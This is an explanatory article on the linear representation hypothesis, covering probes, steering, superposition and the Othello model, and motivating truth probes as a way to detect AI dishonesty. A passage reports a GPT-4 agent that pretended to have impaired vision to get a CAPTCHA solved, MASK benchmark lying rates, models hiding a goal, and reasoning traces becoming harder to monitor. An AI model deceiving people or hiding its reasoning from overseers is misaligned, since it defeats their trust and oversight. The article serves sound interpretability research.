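# The linear representation hypothesis: the evidence, and its limits for reading what language models believe

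## How a language model's internal states are read and changed

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers have been trying for about a decade to work out what those numbers represent. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes concepts as directions in the space that the numbers describe. If that is right, and truth is one of the concepts, a simple calculation might show which statements a model represents as true, regardless of what it writes.

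Researchers test this idea with a small set of tools. Some read a model's internal states, others change them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. Most modern language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can take in information about an earlier noun. In models that generate text, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The feedforward part then processes each position separately.

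Neither part replaces the vector it finds. Each adds to it, so a layer's effect at one position comes to

h(after) = h(before) + attention output + feedforward output

where the feedforward part takes the sum of the first two terms as its input. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the whole architecture this way. The running total at each position is the residual stream. The picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who treat the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that yields one score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

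An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. With one activation per layer for each token, a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, which together contain about 1.3 million numbers.

Nobody reads every token at every layer at once, so a study has to choose which to read. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow common practice and read the final token of a statement, because by that point attention can gather information from the whole statement. The best layer is less clear. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), true and false statements were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, but Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer varied with the task.

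### Directions and linear probes

There is no particular reason to expect a single entry of an activation to stand for a concept such as the past tense. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before but has different numbers in every entry. The rotation preserves lengths and angles, which is why researchers look for directions.

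A direction is a vector v of length one. The position of an activation h along it is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries: v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …. When two directions have a dot product of zero, they are at right angles, and moving an activation along one doesn't change its position along the other. Researchers hope to find features along these directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" broadly, for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate in activations.

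The usual way to find a direction is to train a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled inputs, for instance statements marked true or false, and saves one activation from each. The model itself stays fixed. A separate classifier then learns to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. With logistic regression, the commonest method, the predicted probability of "true" is

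p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to maximize the probability of the correct labels. The probe's direction is w scaled to length one. The points where p equals one half form a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

A cruder method needs no training. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

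v = μ(true) − μ(false)

This direction, the difference of means, can be quite different from the one logistic regression finds. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. Suppose the model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. The unrelated feature then shifts every activation a little along the truth direction, which makes true and false statements harder to separate. Logistic regression compensates by tilting its direction to reduce this interference. The probe then classifies statements better, but it no longer points where the model encodes truth. In a difference of means, the unrelated feature cancels out if it is equally common among true and false statements.

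When the only goal is classification, the tilt helps, and Marks and Tegmark add a similar correction to their own method when the test data resemble the training data. The gap matters more when the goal is to change the model. In their experiments, the two methods classified about equally well, but the difference of means had a stronger effect on the model's output.

Probes need to be tested on held-out examples, which are not used in training. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred activations, including a random one, so a high score on the training data is little evidence that it has found a real pattern. *How Context Shapes Truth* used a typical split, training on 80% of the statements and testing on the other 20%. Logistic regression and another linear method did best. The difference of means was reasonably accurate, and a small neural network, which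 can draw curved boundaries, did worse than the linear methods. Held-out statements from the same dataset share topics and phrasing with the training statements, so Marks and Tegmark also tested probes on datasets with different subjects and sentence structures from the one used in training. A probe is much less likely to pass this test by accident.

Many studies report a probe's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance. A value of 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards, so reversing the sign of its scores would make the ranking perfect.

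### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take four statements with these invented activations:

| Statement | Label | Activation | Position along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (2, 5) | 5.2 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | (−1, 1) | 0.2 |

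The true statements average (3, 4) and the false ones (0, 0). The difference of means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). The score for Paris is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, and the other scores are calculated the same way. A natural boundary is halfway between the two averages, at a score of 2.5. All four statements fall on the correct side.

We then test the probe on two held-out statements. "Lima is in Peru" has the activation (1, 2) and scores 2.2. "Oslo is in Spain" has the activation (2, 0) and scores 1.2. The probe labels both false, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1 because the true statement scores higher than the false one. The direction still ranks the new statements correctly, but the boundary is too high to separate them. Reporting only accuracy or only AUROC can obscure this.

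To push the Chicago activation across the boundary, add four units of v:

(1, −1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 2.2)

The new score is 3.8, so the probe now labels the statement true. This result was guaranteed, because v has length one and adding αv to an activation always raises the score by exactly α. To find out whether the model would now answer that Chicago is in Canada, one has to put the altered activation back into the model and run the later layers, because the arithmetic only determines the probe's score.

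### Changing activations while the model runs

Doing this is called steering. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces each activation h with

h + αv

and lets the model carry on. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment by Tigges and others in which subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment.

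Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with one the model produced in another run. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, two solved examples followed by the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and had it complete the verdict with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They also saved the activations from an otherwise identical prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the claim true. Then they ran the Chicago prompt repeatedly, each time swapping in the Toronto activation at a single layer and token position, and recorded how far the odds moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

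Most swaps had little effect, and the ones that mattered fell into three groups. The first was at the city's name, where the activation presumably encodes which city it is. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The third was at the last word of the claim and its full stop. Those tokens are the same in both prompts, so the difference in their activations must have come from earlier in the sentence. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the model stores a summary of the statement there, perhaps including its truth, and they searched those activations for truth directions, along which true and false statements separate.

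An activation carries a lot of information besides the feature of interest, so a narrower kind of patching replaces only the activation's position along one direction. In the worked example, copying Tokyo's whole activation into the Chicago run would give (2, 5). Copying only its position along v gives (4.24, 3.32), which has Tokyo's score of 5.2 and keeps the part of Chicago's activation perpendicular to v.

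Unlike probes and patching, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to name a feature in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which holds more directions than the activation has dimensions. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total weight on the directions used, so most directions get zero weight for any given input. The method is motivated by superposition, the idea that models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Researchers name a direction by looking at which texts activate it. Lee and colleagues recount the best-known case, a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge; turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge. The rebuilt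 activation is never exact, though. Ferrando and colleagues cite an estimate that the part left out makes up between 1% and 15% of the variance, and that part may still affect the model's computation.

### Why read beliefs from the inside

Models sometimes assert things that they apparently represent as false. Marks and Tegmark cite a case that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have impaired vision. Its private notes showed that it was making up an excuse. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 30 models factual questions in a neutral way, then asked about the same facts in prompts that encouraged false answers, and counted how often the two answers disagreed. Among the ten models whose lying rates they list, the rate ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models are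 now old, but the study also found that models trained with more computing power answered factual questions more accurately and were, if anything, less honest.

That method assumes the neutral answer is sincere, so a model that gave the same false answer both times would count as honest. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a case in which two models both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them has it. Because both models give the same denial, anything that distinguishes the lie from the honest answer must be inside the models.

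Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in the CAPTCHA case this reasoning exposed the agent's behavior. Written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models can solve harder problems without written reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows.

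Researchers can look for beliefs in a model's activations instead, but a probe's high score does not show that it detects belief. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) notes that a direction can predict a label without being the concept the label names, and that a probe can succeed even if the model does not use what the probe found. Any supposed readout of belief therefore raises three questions. Can a probe recover the information from examples it has never seen? Does the model use the information, so that changing it changes the output as the concept predicts? Is the information a belief, or something else that correlates with truth in the data?

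## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Reading a model's belief from a direction in its activations only makes sense if some form of the linear representation hypothesis is true. Researchers use that name for several claims, which need different evidence. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis its current form. They propose that one can break an activation down into features that make sense separately, and that each feature has its own direction, so that

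h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A network may need many nonlinear steps to work out that a sentence is sarcastic, but the hypothesis is only about how it stores the result.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether the equation holds depends on what counts as a feature. They considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property humans can understand. They provisionally chose properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they call slightly circular.

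### Strong and weak versions

The slogan "networks represent features as directions" also leaves open how many features it covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak version, which covers "some or many" of the features a network uses, from a strong version, which covers "all (or the vast majority of)" them. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, thinks the evidence supports the weak version well and that the strong version is probably false.

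Part of the argument against the strong version is that a system can know something without storing it in any one place. A chess program might move its knights correctly because many small circuits and heuristics together produce legal moves, without any direction that represents the rule. If so, a researcher who finds no direction for a fact can't conclude that the model doesn't know it. The strong version matters most for plans to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. A truth probe requires only that truth be one of the features with a direction.

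A counterexample can refute the strong version. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. (Smith's "vast majority" would survive a few such cases, but Lee and colleagues restate the strong version without that qualifier.)

The weak version is much harder to refute. Whenever a feature has no direction, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the "some" that do, or that the researchers defined it badly. The second reply is sometimes right. In a model trained on Othello games, linear probes decoded the board far better once researchers relabelled "black" and "white" as "mine" and "yours". Finding directions for some features doesn't establish a general rule either. Lee and colleagues point out that we can infer little about one feature from evidence about another, that two studies of "gender" may concern different things (the pair king and queen,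 or stereotypes about nurses), and that new models keep replacing the ones already tested. The weak version is therefore close to certain, but it gives almost no reason to expect a direction for truth in particular.

### Reading and steering at the last layer

Even for a single concept, "linear" has three meanings in the literature, according to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023). Under the subspace notion, when pairs of words differ in one concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, the differences between their vectors all point the same way. Under the measurement notion, a linear probe can read the concept's probability. Under the intervention notion, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

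Park and colleagues proved that these notions are connected at the point where the model picks its next word. Let λ be the final activation and γ(y) the output vector for word y, which is that word's row in the matrix that produces the scores. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose every such male–female difference points along one direction g. Then λ·g determines which word in each pair is more likely, so g is a linear probe for gender. The measurement notion therefore follows from the subspace notion.

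An intervention adds a positive multiple of a vector s to λ. This raises the log-odds of queen over king if s·g is positive, and leaves the choice between English and French unchanged if s·g′ = 0, where g′ is the English–French direction. A good steering vector must meet both conditions, and g may not. For example, with the invented directions g = (1, 0) and g′ = (1, 1), adding g also pushes the output towards French, because g·g′ = 1. Adding s = (1, −1) changes only the gender, because s·g = 1 and s·g′ = 0.

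### The causal inner product

Training doesn't fix the angle between concept directions, so the 45-degree angle between g and g′ in this example doesn't necessarily mean that gender and language overlap in the model. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the transpose of A's inverse, every product λ·γ(y) stays the same. The model's predictions are therefore identical, but the angles between its concept directions can change.

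Park and colleagues therefore looked for a better way to measure angles. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Their rule is that such concepts should be at right angles. An inner product is a generalised dot product, which one can write as

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

for a suitable symmetric matrix M. It is a causal inner product if ⟨g, g′⟩ = 0 for every pair of separable concepts. In the example, a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) works. It also turns the reading direction into the steering direction: Mg = (1, −1), which is s. This is no accident. The vector Mg always has a positive dot product with g and a zero dot product with g′, and those were the two conditions for steering.

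Nobody can list every concept in order to find M, so Park and colleagues add an assumption. If one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells one little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Let s = Mg and s′ = Mg′ be the two steering directions. By the assumption, s·γ and s′·γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, which means sᵀCs′ = 0, where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors.
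2. Substituting for s and s′ gives gᵀMCMg′ = 0.
3. The rule about right angles already requires gᵀMg′ = 0. The two conditions become the same if MCM = M, and so if M = C⁻¹.

Other solutions exist, because one positive number can be chosen freely for each dimension. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among the solutions, so they used this one, which is the simplest.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* reports tests of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, each represented by pairs of words. For 26 of them, the difference between the vectors of the two words in a pair lined up with a direction computed from the other pairs, far more closely than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Adding a concept's vector could also steer the model's output. After "Long live the", the model's most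 likely next word was "king". Adding 0.2 times the male-to-female vector made it "queen", and at 0.3 "king" was no longer in the top five.

The directions for most separable concepts were also nearly at right angles, but this is weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues cite later work in which the same kind of rescaling made random vectors nearly perpendicular, even though they were not causally separable. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also reports that the pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it should not.

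The proofs cover only the final layer, and Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers. The proofs rely on λ being multiplied directly by the output vectors, whereas an activation in an intermediate layer must first pass through several nonlinear layers. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extend the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being about an animal, but still only at the final layer.

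### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues argue that we can't say whether the hypothesis is true without specifying a model, a location inside it, a feature and a dataset. Results can vary widely between datasets. For example, the same word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

Their definition also separates two claims that the literature often mixes. One concerns the formation of a representation. A model has formed a linear representation of a feature if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

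average over the dataset of loss(Wh + b, correct label) ≤ ε

where h is the activation at the chosen location, the loss measures the probe's error and ε is the largest average error allowed. In other words, the feature is linearly decodable. The other claim concerns use. The model causally uses the representation if a specified change to h produces the matching change in the model's output. A probe can establish formation, but only an intervention can test use.

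Under this definition, a claim about truth might be that in Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe at layer 15 and the last token of a statement is at least 95% accurate at separating true from false statements about which country a city is in. One experiment could show that to be false. But the claim doesn't cover other kinds of statements or whether the model uses the information. The definition also lets a researcher choose an easy dataset or a generous ε, so a testable claim can still be unimportant.

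In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) think that this kind of specification still leaves out which changes to a representation count as mere changes of description. They see the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ on which changes count this way.

Rescaling activations can change the angle between a steering vector and a probe without changing the network's outputs. For example, a steering vector and a probe might both be (1, 1). If we double the second entry of every activation and adjust the later weights to keep the outputs the same, the steering vector must become (1, 2) to have the same effect, and the probe must become (1, ½) to give the same scores. Their dot product is still 2, but the cosine of the angle between them falls from 1 to 0.8. If such rescaling is only a change of description, the angle has no meaning until someone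 chooses an inner product. If only rotations count as changes of description, the angle is meaningful. In both cases, differences between activations that are parallel remain parallel.

Yao and colleagues apply this to a study by Arditi and others of a direction that governs whether a model refuses requests. The researchers added the vector to activations in one experiment, where its length mattered, and removed the activations' component along its direction in another, where its length didn't matter. Yao and colleagues accept both results, but object to treating them as evidence about the same object without explaining what connects them. Researchers who find a truth direction with a probe and then steer with it need to explain that connection too.

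### Superposition

In n dimensions, at most n directions can all be perpendicular to one another. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, an activation in Llama-3.1-8B could represent only 4,096 features, which seems too few for everything a text might be about. Superposition allows more features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

To see how many there are, build each direction by setting each of its d entries to 1/√d or −1/√d on the toss of a coin. Every such vector has length one. The dot product of two of them is an average of d random signs, so it is usually close to zero; for d = 4,096, its typical size is 0.016. The chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Since m vectors form about m²/2 pairs, a set of m vectors with no overlap above μ must exist whenever

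m² e^(−dμ²/2) < 1

For 4,096 dimensions and a maximum overlap of 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Raising the maximum to 0.2 guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷.

Superposition causes interference between features. The dot product of an activation with one feature's direction gives that feature's strength plus a little of every other active feature. Five active features with overlaps of 0.1 could shift the reading by almost half a unit, so superposition is only practical when few features are active at once.

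Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have one of −0.81. The network's last step turns negative numbers into zero, which removes the larger interference, and adding a negative constant can cancel the smaller. In a related experiment, a network without this last step never stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

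Making features readable by linear probes takes more dimensions than storing them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish linear representation, in which activations are weighted sums of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which linear probes can recover every feature's strength to within a small error. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. For linear probes, about k² log m is enough, and Garg and colleagues prove that the number can't be much lower. The k² arises because active features interfere with each other's readings. To keep the total error from k features below ε, each overlap between directions has to stay below ε/k, and the number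 of dimensions needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted overlap.

Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But at realistic sizes, capacity depends heavily on how few features are active together. With 4,096 dimensions again and an allowed error of 0.5, the coin-toss formula guarantees the 28,000 directions above if five features are active. If ten are active, the permitted overlap falls to 0.05 and the formula guarantees only about a dozen directions, far fewer than the 4,096 perpendicular ones available anyway. This is a worst case, in which all the interference adds up instead of partly cancelling, and a trained network may arrange its directions better than coin tosses do.

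Garg and colleagues also show that the direction that stores a feature can differ from the best probe for it. A probe for "cat" needs to be nearly perpendicular to the direction that stores "happy", but the directions that store "cat" and "happy" may overlap. In an extreme construction, a probe is almost perpendicular to the direction that stores its feature and still reads the feature accurately. The tilt that Marks and Tegmark found in logistic regression is a milder case.

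### Why linearity might arise

Elhage and colleagues argue that storing features linearly makes them easy for later layers to use. Most of a network's computation consists of multiplying vectors by matrices, so the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas features stored in other formats may take several layers to extract. This explains why linear storage would be useful, but it doesn't show that training produces it.

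Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that training leads language models to represent concepts linearly. They used a simplified picture of language in which a few yes-or-no concepts lie behind every text. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word concerns royalty but leaves the gender open. The next word then settles every concept, because each combination of concepts has its own word.

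Their first result concerns contexts that leave a concept open. Suppose the model has learned the same odds of female to male whatever the other concepts are. Then, by the formula for log-odds above, γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) have the same dot product with every such context's activation. The two differences must be identical, except in directions orthogonal to all of those activations. The assumption holds when concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues recognise that it is too strict for real language.

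Their second result drops that assumption and considers contexts that determine the concept. If the context makes clear that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero. The softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, never reaches zero, so gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps) keeps widening the gap between the two scores. In problems of this type, the vector γ(queen) − γ(king) keeps growing, and its direction approaches the one that separates female from male contexts by the widest margin. The same contexts act on every male–female pair, so all the differences end up parallel. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, in which the contexts' activations are fixed. A further theorem allows both the activations and the γ vectors to change during training, but assumes a convenient starting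 point.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. LLaMA-2 showed the predicted alignment between contexts and words, but more weakly. The theory treats activations as entries in a lookup table, one for each context, and has no layers. It therefore applies to any architecture but can't explain what happens between a transformer's first and last layers.

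A different approach asks what a model's final activation must contain if the model predicts text perfectly. Results of this kind are called identifiability results. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive the approximation

λ(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

The brackets contain the log-probability of every possible combination of concepts c given the text x. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all texts. Concepts can have more than two values, and different combinations can produce the same word. The result requires a sufficiently varied vocabulary, text that almost determines the concepts behind it, and some technical conditions on how the probabilities vary.

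If the approximation holds, switching a yes-or-no concept moves the activation along a fixed direction, steering changes the concept's log-probability, and a linear probe can recover the concept. Liu and colleagues tested part of this on the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues used. In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, each concept's probe lined up with its own difference vector and much less with the other concepts' vectors.

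The theorem does not specify which concepts these are. They are hidden causes of the text, and the activation reflects how probable each one is given the text. One such cause might be whether a statement is true, but another might be whether its writer is honest or well informed.

### The layer gap

These theorems about training and prediction describe the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure earlier. Lee and colleagues list several cases. Probes and steering for sentiment and political perspective work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. In a 28-layer model, a study of traits including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal got its best results at layer 15. Researchers have most often found nonlinear representations at the last layer, where the theory gives the least reason to expect them.

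Nobody has explained why representations are more linear in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite work by Skean and others on why these layers often give more useful representations in general, but that work doesn't explain the linearity. Another clue comes from Merullo and others, who found that models represent a relation linearly when its two terms often appear together in the training data, as countries and their capitals do. They found no such representation for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. We don't yet know whether frequency causes the difference. If it does, a model could store common facts linearly and obscure ones in some other way, and a probe trained on capitals would be a poor guide to how the model stores other facts.

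Truth probes usually read the middle layers, but these theorems are about a different part of the model, so they don't by themselves justify a probe at layer 15.

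## What it shows when a concept can be decoded linearly

The case for linear features in a model's middle layers therefore rests on experiments, mostly with linear probes.

### Word analogies

The first well-known results came in 2013, before the transformer, when Mikolov and others found that arithmetic on word vectors could complete analogies. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they computed king − man + woman and picked the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result, ideally "queen".

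How well this works depends on the test. The word vectors mentioned earlier scored 75% on one test but under 30% on BATS, a harder and broader set from 2016. Lee and colleagues took those scores from tests of GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Training on newer text doesn't seem to help much, because the retrained vectors in *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) did about as well on analogies as the originals.

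Linear structure can come from word co-occurrence counts alone. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together, compared with chance. If those counts depend on a few nearly independent traits, such as gender and royalty, vector addition completes analogies. If they depend on a continuous property, such as a date, a linear probe can decode it.

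### Place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for continuous properties in Llama-2 models. They ran names such as "Los Angeles" and "Cleopatra" through the models, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict where the place is or when the person died. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

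On held-out names, probes on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for 39,585 places around the world and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, R² was only 0.36. Small neural networks did barely better than linear probes, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the information is stored linearly.

A linear probe can succeed even when a property doesn't have a single direction to itself. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used some of the same data and found that release dates of songs, books and films lie along a curve in Llama-2-7B. A linear probe can still decode the date if the curve keeps advancing along some direction.

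### The Othello model

The Othello model mentioned earlier is the most instructive case. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, giving it only lists of moves, never a board or the rules. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without the quarter of games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

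Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, but a small neural network used as a probe got as few as 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". They did this because the model predicts moves for both players in turn, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. In their tests, linear probes for the colours were 62–75% accurate, depending on the layer, while those for "mine" and "yours" started at 91% and reached about 99% from the fifth layer on. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*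 (2023) reports that this relabelling works even in a model with one layer.

The first labels, black and white, failed because a linear probe can't compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. If the model stores m along one direction and t along another, black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them, although a small neural network can. This would also account for the 75%. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed black or white at random for the rest would score about 76%.

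An apparent nonlinearity can therefore come from looking for the wrong feature. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. In their hypothetical example, a network computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. Its representation of distance is nonlinear, even though it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity used in the law of gravity.

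In this model, the decoded information also affects the output. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors per position without the change and 0.1 with it. However, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board does, so the model may also use shortcuts that don't need the full board.

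### Common facts and rare ones

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured the link between frequency and linearity for relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They approximated the model's computation by

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the activation at "Miles Davis" in an early or middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The matrix W measures how o responds to small changes in s, averaged over eight examples of the relation. To test the approximation, they used it to edit s so that the model would give a different musician's instrument, and counted how often this worked.

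The success rate correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the two terms of a relation appeared together in the training data. It was usually above 90% once the terms had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The OLMo results held at every stage of training, so linear maps appearing late don't fully explain the pattern. Three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on model size.

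A model can answer correctly without a good linear map. Given a few solved examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits based on a linear map worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. Failing to find a linear map is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

### Why training accuracy proves nothing

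A successful probe can be just as misleading, since it can fit even random labels in its training data. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on 80% of 2,000 labelled statements, which gives 1,600 activations with 4,096 entries each. Thomas Cover's counting argument from the 1960s shows that, with fewer activations than entries, the probe can fit any true/false labelling of the training statements, provided the activations are linearly independent.

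Let C(N, d) be the number of ways to label N points in d dimensions so that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes. Assume the points are in general position, which here means that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Now add another point. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling of the new set, because the boundary leaves the new point on one side or the other. It extends to two if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point without changing the old labels, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so this is possible for C(N, d − 1) labellings. Therefore

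C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

A single point has two labellings, so C(1, d) = 2, and repeating the step gives

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

If N is no larger than d, the brackets contain every binomial coefficient for N − 1, and these add up to 2^(N−1). So C(N, d) = 2^N, which means a linear boundary can produce every possible labelling. With 1,600 points in 4,096 dimensions, it can fit the training labels perfectly, whatever they mean. Even with 8,192 points in the same space, it can produce exactly half of all possible labellings.

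### What held-out examples leave open

Testing the probe on held-out statements solves this problem. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the probe would get about half of the other 400 statements right, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A score of 90% is 16 standard errors above that, so the probe must have found a pattern that the training and held-out statements share.

A probe that scores well on held-out statements may still have learned the wrong pattern. If every true statement in the dataset were about Europe and every false one about Asia, the held-out statements would have the same flaw, so a probe that had learned to detect the continent would score perfectly. Truth and continent would be confounded, meaning that they match on every example, and no amount of similar data could show which one the probe had learned.

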